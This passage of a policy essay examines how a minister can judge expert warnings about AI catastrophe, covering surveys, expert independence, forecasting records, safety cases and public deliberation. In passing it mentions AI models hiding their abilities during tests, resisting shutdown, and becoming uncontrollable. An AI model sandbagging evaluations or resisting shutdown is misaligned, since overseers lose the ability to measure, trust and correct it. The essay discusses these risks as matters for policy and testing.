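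In this study, "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Forecasting tournaments that asked about disasters killing hundreds of millions of people produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in definition makes the estimates hard to compare. A minister who hears that experts see a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe should first ask whether they mean an expensive cyberattack or the end of civilisation.

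Individual estimates need the same care because they can cover different periods and assume different conditions. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, but only if nobody regulated AI or coordinated a slowdown. Because his figure depends on that condition, Williams may be no more pessimistic than Irving about what will happen.

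### Why five warnings may count as one

Experts who agree may not have reached their views separately. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe everything he believes. Their agreement is no evidence that he is right, since they would also agree with him if he were wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when he is right than when he is wrong:

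P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Here H is the claim, X is the first expert and Y is the second.

Suppose a minister thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that some danger from AI is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. An expert then warns her about it, and she judges that he would be three times as likely to give this warning if the danger were real than if it were not. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by three, which makes them 3 to 19. The probability is now 3 / (3 + 19), or about 14 per cent.

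If four more experts reach the same conclusion independently, she multiplies by three again for each of them:

| Independent warnings | Odds that the danger is real | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| 2 | 9 to 19 | 32% |
| 3 | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| 4 | 81 to 19 | 81% |
| 5 | 243 to 19 | 93% |

But if the other four merely repeat the first, they would have warned the minister whether or not the danger was real. Each of their warnings then multiplies the odds by one, and the probability stays at 14 per cent. Five warnings should nearly convince her only if the experts reached their judgements independently.

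Real experts usually fall between these cases, because they read the same papers and talk to one another. If each of the four later warnings were only 1.2 times as likely when the danger was real as when it was not, the probability would reach about 25 per cent. No minister will know such ratios exactly, but she can ask how each expert came to hold the view, which may tell her more than consulting a sixth expert.

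A minister should check whether experts reached their views independently, especially if they share web forums, employers or funders. The same applies to official bodies that cite one another, as British ones did over loss of control of AI. Sceptics can repeat one another too. The minister also needs to count experts who disagree. If a warning is three times as likely when there is danger as when there is none, an independent reassurance that is three times as likely when there is no danger cancels it. She will therefore overestimate the danger if she hears only from people who volunteer to raise the alarm.

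Experts can confer and still judge independently. Goldman allows that an expert adds evidence of her own if she hears a colleague's reasons, looks hard for flaws and finds none. This makes the Delphi results hard to interpret. Participants may have converged because they found the reasons convincing or because they did not want to stand apart. Anonymity reduces the social pressure but does not remove it. A cautious reader could compare the last round with the first, when nobody had seen the others' answers.

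### Who counts as an expert

The minister could also ask how other experts rate the two who disagree. Goldman treats degrees and professional licences as summaries of such ratings. A medical degree, for example, certifies that the graduate has mastered the methods and facts that doctors consider basic. No institution can certify expertise in AI catastrophe in this way, because researchers have not agreed on the methods. A doctorate in machine learning shows that someone understands how to train a model. Field quotes Yampolskiy's remark that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert", and likewise an AI developer is not necessarily an expert in AI safety.

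The survey teams therefore had to choose their own definitions. O'Donovan and colleagues invited people who had written papers in four AI-related categories of an online archive since 2020. Those invited included scientists who used AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who studied it. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People could also nominate themselves.

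Both definitions are reasonable, but they lead to different answers. As with the 2026 survey of security practitioners, people who chose to work on AI risk will probably be more worried than AI researchers in general. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their participants had no proven record as forecasters. A broad sample avoids this problem but includes many people who have never examined the question closely.

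Even if a survey defines "expert" soundly, the people who reply may be unusual. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed responses from about 4 per cent of the authors they invited. Of the 826 people whose invitations Saeri and colleagues could track, 20 per cent took part. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation to an AI Impacts survey, suggested in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". Grace replies to critics in her AI Impacts *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust her method is because of misunderstandings.

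The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University was an extreme case of self-selection. Before the event, the median answer to a question adapted from Grace's survey was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap between this answer and the survey's partly to who chose to attend, though the question was worded slightly differently and more than two years had passed since the survey.

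Officials can reduce the problem by asking for results broken down by group. In Field's survey, respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Academics averaged 3.27, engineers and researchers in industry 3.57, and AI safety researchers 1.57. The gap is wide, but the survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme that funded it.

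### Marketing and personal sacrifice

A novice can often discover an expert's interests more easily than the expert's competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. This difference could arise without anyone lying, because a company can choose to fund studies of its most promising drugs.

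In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) accuses AI companies of using fear the way tobacco companies used doubt. Like critics of the 2023 extinction statement, he thinks such warnings distract from existing harms, and he adds that they make the companies look indispensable. He points out that executives who called for a pause in March 2023 did not pause. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and then praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed.

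The sequence fits his charge but does not prove it. Kayser-Bril has no document showing that executives planned a diversion, and thinks it more likely that they saw the story was working and kept telling it. A company that sincerely feared its product but also feared losing to its rivals might behave the same way. People in the industry also do not seem especially alarmed. Field's industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, and O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much. If the warnings are marketing, most staff are not taking part, though the charge is mainly about chief executives.

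Some warnings also cost the speaker money, as Jacob Coxon's did when he resigned from Anthropic. Such a sacrifice is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, but much weaker evidence that he is right, because people also give up money for mistaken beliefs.

A whole field can also have an interest in what outsiders believe. Goldman notes that researchers competing for funds may exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders. AI safety researchers have more work if AI is dangerous, and other AI researchers may lose money or freedom if governments believe it is. When both sides have something to gain, comparing their interests does little to help a novice choose between them. She learns more when experts say something their own side would prefer not to hear.

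### What a good forecasting record proves

Goldman thought that an expert's past success might be the best evidence. Ordinary people cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but they can see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. If she is right again and again, they can conclude without learning astronomy that she knows something they don't.

Non-experts can now check forecasts of AI progress in this way. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people, including experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the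 experts 8.6 per cent. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

More recent forecasters did better on some questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the predictions of 421 people, most of whom worked in or studied AI. Their median forecast for the top AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7. They expected 62 per cent on a set of hacking problems, but AI reached 82. They were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

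Three-quarters of these forecasters also gave advanced AI more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their accuracy on mathematics gives little reason to trust them on this, because they could predict test scores by extending the trend in past scores, and there is no such trend for extinction. Predicting a catastrophe also requires judging whether capable systems will act harmfully, whether defenders will stop them and how governments will respond. The forecasters' mixed record on revenue and public opinion suggests that skill at predicting test scores does not carry over reliably even to less distant questions.

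The tournament gives more direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers to their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The best short-term forecasters were about as worried as the worst. However, many of the 38 questions were not about AI, so a larger set of AI questions might reveal a connection.

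Waiting to see whose forecast comes true is a slow way to learn which expert to trust. Suppose one expert gives a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years and another gives 0.1 per cent. If five years pass safely, the first had put the chance of that at 90 per cent and the second at 99.9 per cent. A minister who had trusted them equally should now favour the second only by about 53 to 47. She would learn much more from a catastrophe, but too late to act on it.

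Track records help non-experts judge arguments that depend on predictions about AI capabilities. In Field's survey, 42 per cent of respondents agreed that AI better than the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about. A sceptic who gives this reason has a weak case if he has repeatedly underestimated AI. His record matters less if he argues that even very capable systems will remain obedient tools.

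### What a ministry could do

A ministry that employs its own testers, as Britain does, can check some disputed technical claims itself. The testers should not depend on a developer for pay or future work, and they need a legal right to see the evidence. With that right, officials with security clearance could examine confidential evidence, which readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic could not. Testers can establish that a model hides its abilities or breaks into a network, but the ministry would still need outside judgement on the chance of a catastrophe, which testers cannot measure.

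A ministry could appoint two opposed teams of experts from communities that do not share funders or employers. Each member should write down an estimate and the reasons for it before meeting the others, so that the ministry can see how many separate opinions it has. The teams would then answer each other's objections in writing, which gives fluent speakers less of an advantage. Saeri and colleagues suggest adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on research designed to resolve their dispute. The teams may never agree, but they could identify a test on which they expect different results, and the ministry's own staff could run it.

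Giving each side of a dispute one team can make their evidence look equal when it is not. Goldman observes that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. A ministry that gave each group one team would make the creationists look more credible than they are. The ministry should therefore ask a third group, with no stake in the outcome, to report how well each team answered the other.

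Finally, the ministry could publish its reasons. It would list which claims its staff had tested and which it had accepted on trust, name the main objections, and say what evidence would change its conclusion. It would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but could say where its conclusion depended on them. It should also publish the experts' predictions with deadlines, such as whether a model will resist shutdown in a realistic test by the end of the following year. The next minister could then check which experts had been right without being an expert herself.

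## What public debate loses when AI threats are treated as technical

Even trustworthy experts cannot make some of a ministry's decisions for it. Suppose its testers report that an AI model for identifying targets mistakes a civilian car for a military vehicle once in every 1,000 cases. They can measure the error rate and work out how fog or darkness would change it, but they cannot tell the minister whether that rate is acceptable. She has to weigh the risk to the people in those cars, who live in another country and have no vote in hers, against the lives of soldiers the model might protect.

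Hansen and Nissenbaum complained that technification makes such choices look like matters for specialists. How far their complaint applies to AI depends on who makes these choices now.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, relies heavily on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project and helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr treated finding out what may go wrong, how often and how badly as a scientific task. How much of that risk to accept depends on what people value, so he thought that technologists in a democracy should supply the numbers and leave the decision to others.

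Even complete numbers leave the decision open. Suppose a town of 10,000 people must choose between two power stations. One would kill about one resident a year through pollution. The other would be clean, but would have a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident that kills 100 residents. Each resident's yearly chance of being killed is the same:

Pollution: 1 / 10,000 = 0.0001

Accident: 0.01 × 100 / 10,000 = 0.0001

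Engineers call this individual risk. Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people, and only the clean station poses it. The town cannot work out from the arithmetic how much worse a disaster is than the same number of separate deaths. Starr thought democracies weigh both kinds of risk, while autocracies and armed forces give too much weight to societal risk. People who fear an AI catastrophe and people who want governments to deal with existing harms disagree partly about this weighting, so better tests would not settle their dispute.

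Measuring a risk and deciding what to do about it are not always easy to separate. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that a sound probability estimate needs either a record of similar events, such as insurers have for car crashes, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so an expert who puts its probability at 10 per cent is giving a personal judgement, which their values may affect.

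A method of measurement can also hide a choice about whom to count. Khlaaf and Myers West describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians an attack in Gaza might affect. It did not account for phones that were switched off or for children without phones. Other experts could have corrected this, but only if they knew how the algorithm worked.

### How older industries use safety limits

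Khlaaf and Myers West compare AI with industries in which a failure can kill, such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers there work towards a limit that already exists. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once a year and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The emergency valve may then fail on no more than one occasion in 5,000, or 0.02 per cent, which means it must reach level 3 on a standard scale:

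| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–10% | 10–100 |
| 2 | 0.1–1% | 100–1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01–0.1% | 1,000–10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001–0.01% | 10,000–100,000 |

The engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Aviation regulators also certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general.

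AI companies have borrowed this vocabulary and, according to Khlaaf and Myers West, changed its meaning. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to help set a target, but a safety case should show that a system meets an existing one. Other proposed safety cases would claim that a model will not cause a large-scale catastrophe, without defining "catastrophe" or giving a probability. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI it usually means probing a model for harmful answers, which reveals little about whether the model can recognise a tank in bad weather.

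They call this "safety revisionism" and think it is most dangerous in defence, where an officer may assume that a model with a safety case has met the usual military standard. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to decide how to evaluate large AI models for military use. The task force tested general capabilities, and the department then set up a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". The navy's chief information officer, by contrast, warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

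Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of using fear of China and of human extinction to justify faster adoption and looser limits. They argue that because no public body has set a limit, people with an interest in selling AI decide how many deaths are tolerable.

### Does the comparison hold?

Later work supports the claim that public limits are missing. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single authoritative set of thresholds for severe AI risk, although governments had made this a goal at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers partly on whether they had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk. One developer scored zero both on this and on justifying any departure from other industries' norms. That is only one company, but OpenAI also wrote the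 "Critical" threshold that British testers later used to check its models.

Khlaaf and Myers West overstate the role of broad democratic deliberation when they write that American safety limits came largely from it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, which they cite, date from 1983, about 25 years after the first American nuclear power stations opened. Starr, an engineer, had also helped to decide what was acceptable by recommending an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life.

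Starr's division of labour is also too strict. Democracies often let specialist regulators set limits, such as those on food additives, under laws that a parliament can change. As long as the parliament can overrule the specialists, this need not be a sign of autocracy, though Khlaaf and Myers West imply that it is.

Khlaaf and Myers West's comparison works best for a model with one job. A ministry can set an error limit for a targeting model and check whether the model meets it. But a safety case needs a defined setting, which a model that anyone can rent does not have. They also dismiss many claims about AI's capabilities as speculation, and that dismissal has held up poorly. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success in Britain's hardest hacking test reveals a danger that safety cases for particular uses would miss, though it does not show that the model is fit to choose targets.

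Developers do not always want looser limits. In the 2026 dispute over autonomous weapons, Anthropic wanted a stricter limit than the Pentagon did. The officials responsible answered to an elected president, so by Starr's standard the decision was at least out of technologists' hands, but the law set no limit that the public could hold those officials to.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) considers the companies' own frameworks more promising. These might lead to agreed thresholds, which outside auditors would ideally apply to every company. The thresholds would then be consistent, but the people at risk would not gain any say in them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that affected members of the public should help decide what risk is acceptable, alongside developers and standards bodies.

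### Who gets asked about safety

In autumn 2023 the philosopher Shannon Vallor and her colleague Ewa Luger criticised the British government for seeking knowledge about AI safety almost entirely from technical experts. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety* quotes the Frontier AI Taskforce's promise to hire such experts "at start-up speed". Vallor and Luger agreed that the government needed them, but gave examples of what engineers had missed elsewhere. Car designers assumed that seatbelts and crash-test dummies made for the average man would protect everyone, and women died at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, were less accurate on darker skin and so often missed dangerously low levels during the Covid pandemic.

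These examples support consulting more kinds of expert, since a doctor could have spotted both errors, but they are weaker evidence that the public should decide. Vallor and Luger are more persuasive on questions that no additional expert could settle. They asked whose values the government meant when it wanted advanced AI to stay aligned with "our values and intentions", and to whom the risk was low when it left "low risk" systems out of the Bletchley Park summit. Their criticism is stronger since 2025, when the institute that grew out of the taskforce stopped working on bias.

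Academic research on AI catastrophe has a similar gap. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 publications on AI and existential risk, selected from a September 2024 search of two large academic databases. Almost none discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as investment, the supply of chips or political conditions. Most treated AI as something that develops by itself. Many also gave probabilities. The review argues that these make an author look like an expert because numbers seem more objective than a careful description.

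This gap affects which remedies people consider. If companies release unsafe models because they fear losing to rivals, as the employees implied in their letter of July 2026, a law that binds every company may help more than another technical safeguard.

Bareis and colleagues go further and call these dangers "wishful worries" that policymakers need not prioritise, but their evidence does not support this. A paper can ignore the chip supply and still be right that a very capable AI would be hard to control, and a closer look at institutions might make the danger seem greater. The researchers praise the philosopher David Thorstad for pointing to slowing hardware growth and falling research productivity, but METR's assessment of Anthropic has since found progress speeding up. They also acknowledge that critics seem to publish outside the two databases they searched, so their choice of databases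 may explain some of the gap.

### UN advice on terrorists and AI

United Nations guidance shows how expert opinion can come to look like neutral fact. In *The inescapable future of AI-enabled security*, Martini (2026) argues that the expert ratings in two 2021 reports by the UN Counter-Terrorism Centre and a UN crime research institute made speculation look like measurement. The two bodies acknowledged that nobody had found concrete evidence that terrorists were interested in using AI, but called it "prudent to assume" that terrorists knew about it. When they asked 27 experts how likely terrorists were to use AI maliciously, 12 answered "very likely" and 15 "somewhat likely". The experts also rated fictional scenarios, giving a likelihood of 2.8 out of 5 to one in which a swarm of drones kills an activist.

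The reports treated political objections in much the same way. They warned that using AI against terrorists could threaten privacy and other human rights, but presented these concerns as challenges for the authorities to overcome. Counterterrorism specialists can estimate how many plots a surveillance system might detect, but they cannot determine from that estimate whether the system is worth the loss of privacy.

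Press coverage then understated the experts' uncertainty further. In June 2025, Koithara's *UN says terrorist use of AI is 'very likely'* presented one of the reports as new. Only 12 of the 27 experts had chosen the answer that the headline attributed to the UN.

Martini studied the wording of two reports, so the study cannot show whether they changed any government's policy or whether the threat is real. Martini also treats the reports' admissions of uncertainty as a way of building up the threat, so it is hard to see what wording would have escaped criticism. Specialists can also calm such fears. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

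### The case for relying on experts

People cannot debate a danger they have never heard of, and a public meeting would not reveal that a model was hiding its abilities during a test. Experts have to act first on dangers like this, sometimes in private, as with an unpatched software flaw.

Public deliberation is also slow. Khlaaf and Myers West concede that society may need years or decades to agree on safety thresholds. AI changes much faster, and a limit that took ten years to negotiate might apply to systems no longer in use. That is a strong reason not to wait for agreement, and governments do not have to. The United States licensed nuclear reactors long before it had official safety goals. A legislature could similarly set a provisional limit for AI targeting errors and revise it every year.

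The Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which leaves military AI aside, argues that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that experts will probably never agree about AI risk. It therefore favours measures that are useful whichever side is right, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. This is a good reason not to ban things because of one group's forecast. But a company that builds a system its own staff think might kill everyone is also acting on a controversial belief, and the people it endangers can reasonably reject that belief too.

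Expert warnings can also start a public debate. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several new efforts by Republicans and Democrats to regulate AI in the week after Jacob Coxon and other AI company employees spoke out. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their existing bill to create a federal programme for assessing AI systems, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Two members of the House were promoting a compulsory, human-operated "kill switch".

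Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" Sanders said. He was claiming the right to judge without technical training, yet several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

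### Is AI less technified than cyber security was in 2009?

In 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum thought computer experts had unusual authority partly because nobody expected the public to understand networks. In 2026 politicians freely contradict AI experts. President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, warned Congress not to smother innovation. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 74 per cent of Americans said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies and 91 per cent wanted safety guardrails. Sanders said AI had been a major issue in the midterm elections. The comparison with 2009 is rough, but Hansen and Nissenbaum did not describe a similar public dispute over computer networks.

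The decisions themselves have changed much less. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Companies still write their own standards under the White House accord, and Anthropic decided which parts of METR's evidence the public saw.

Much of the public argument is also about whether the danger is real, the question specialists can help with most. Neither calling the danger a hoax nor calling for a slowdown settles how much risk a regulator should allow. The Sanders bill attempts to set a limit by banning any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or is capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction. Technical staff in the new department would most likely decide which systems fit that description. If Congress left the definition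 that loose, those staff would be deciding how much risk the country accepts.
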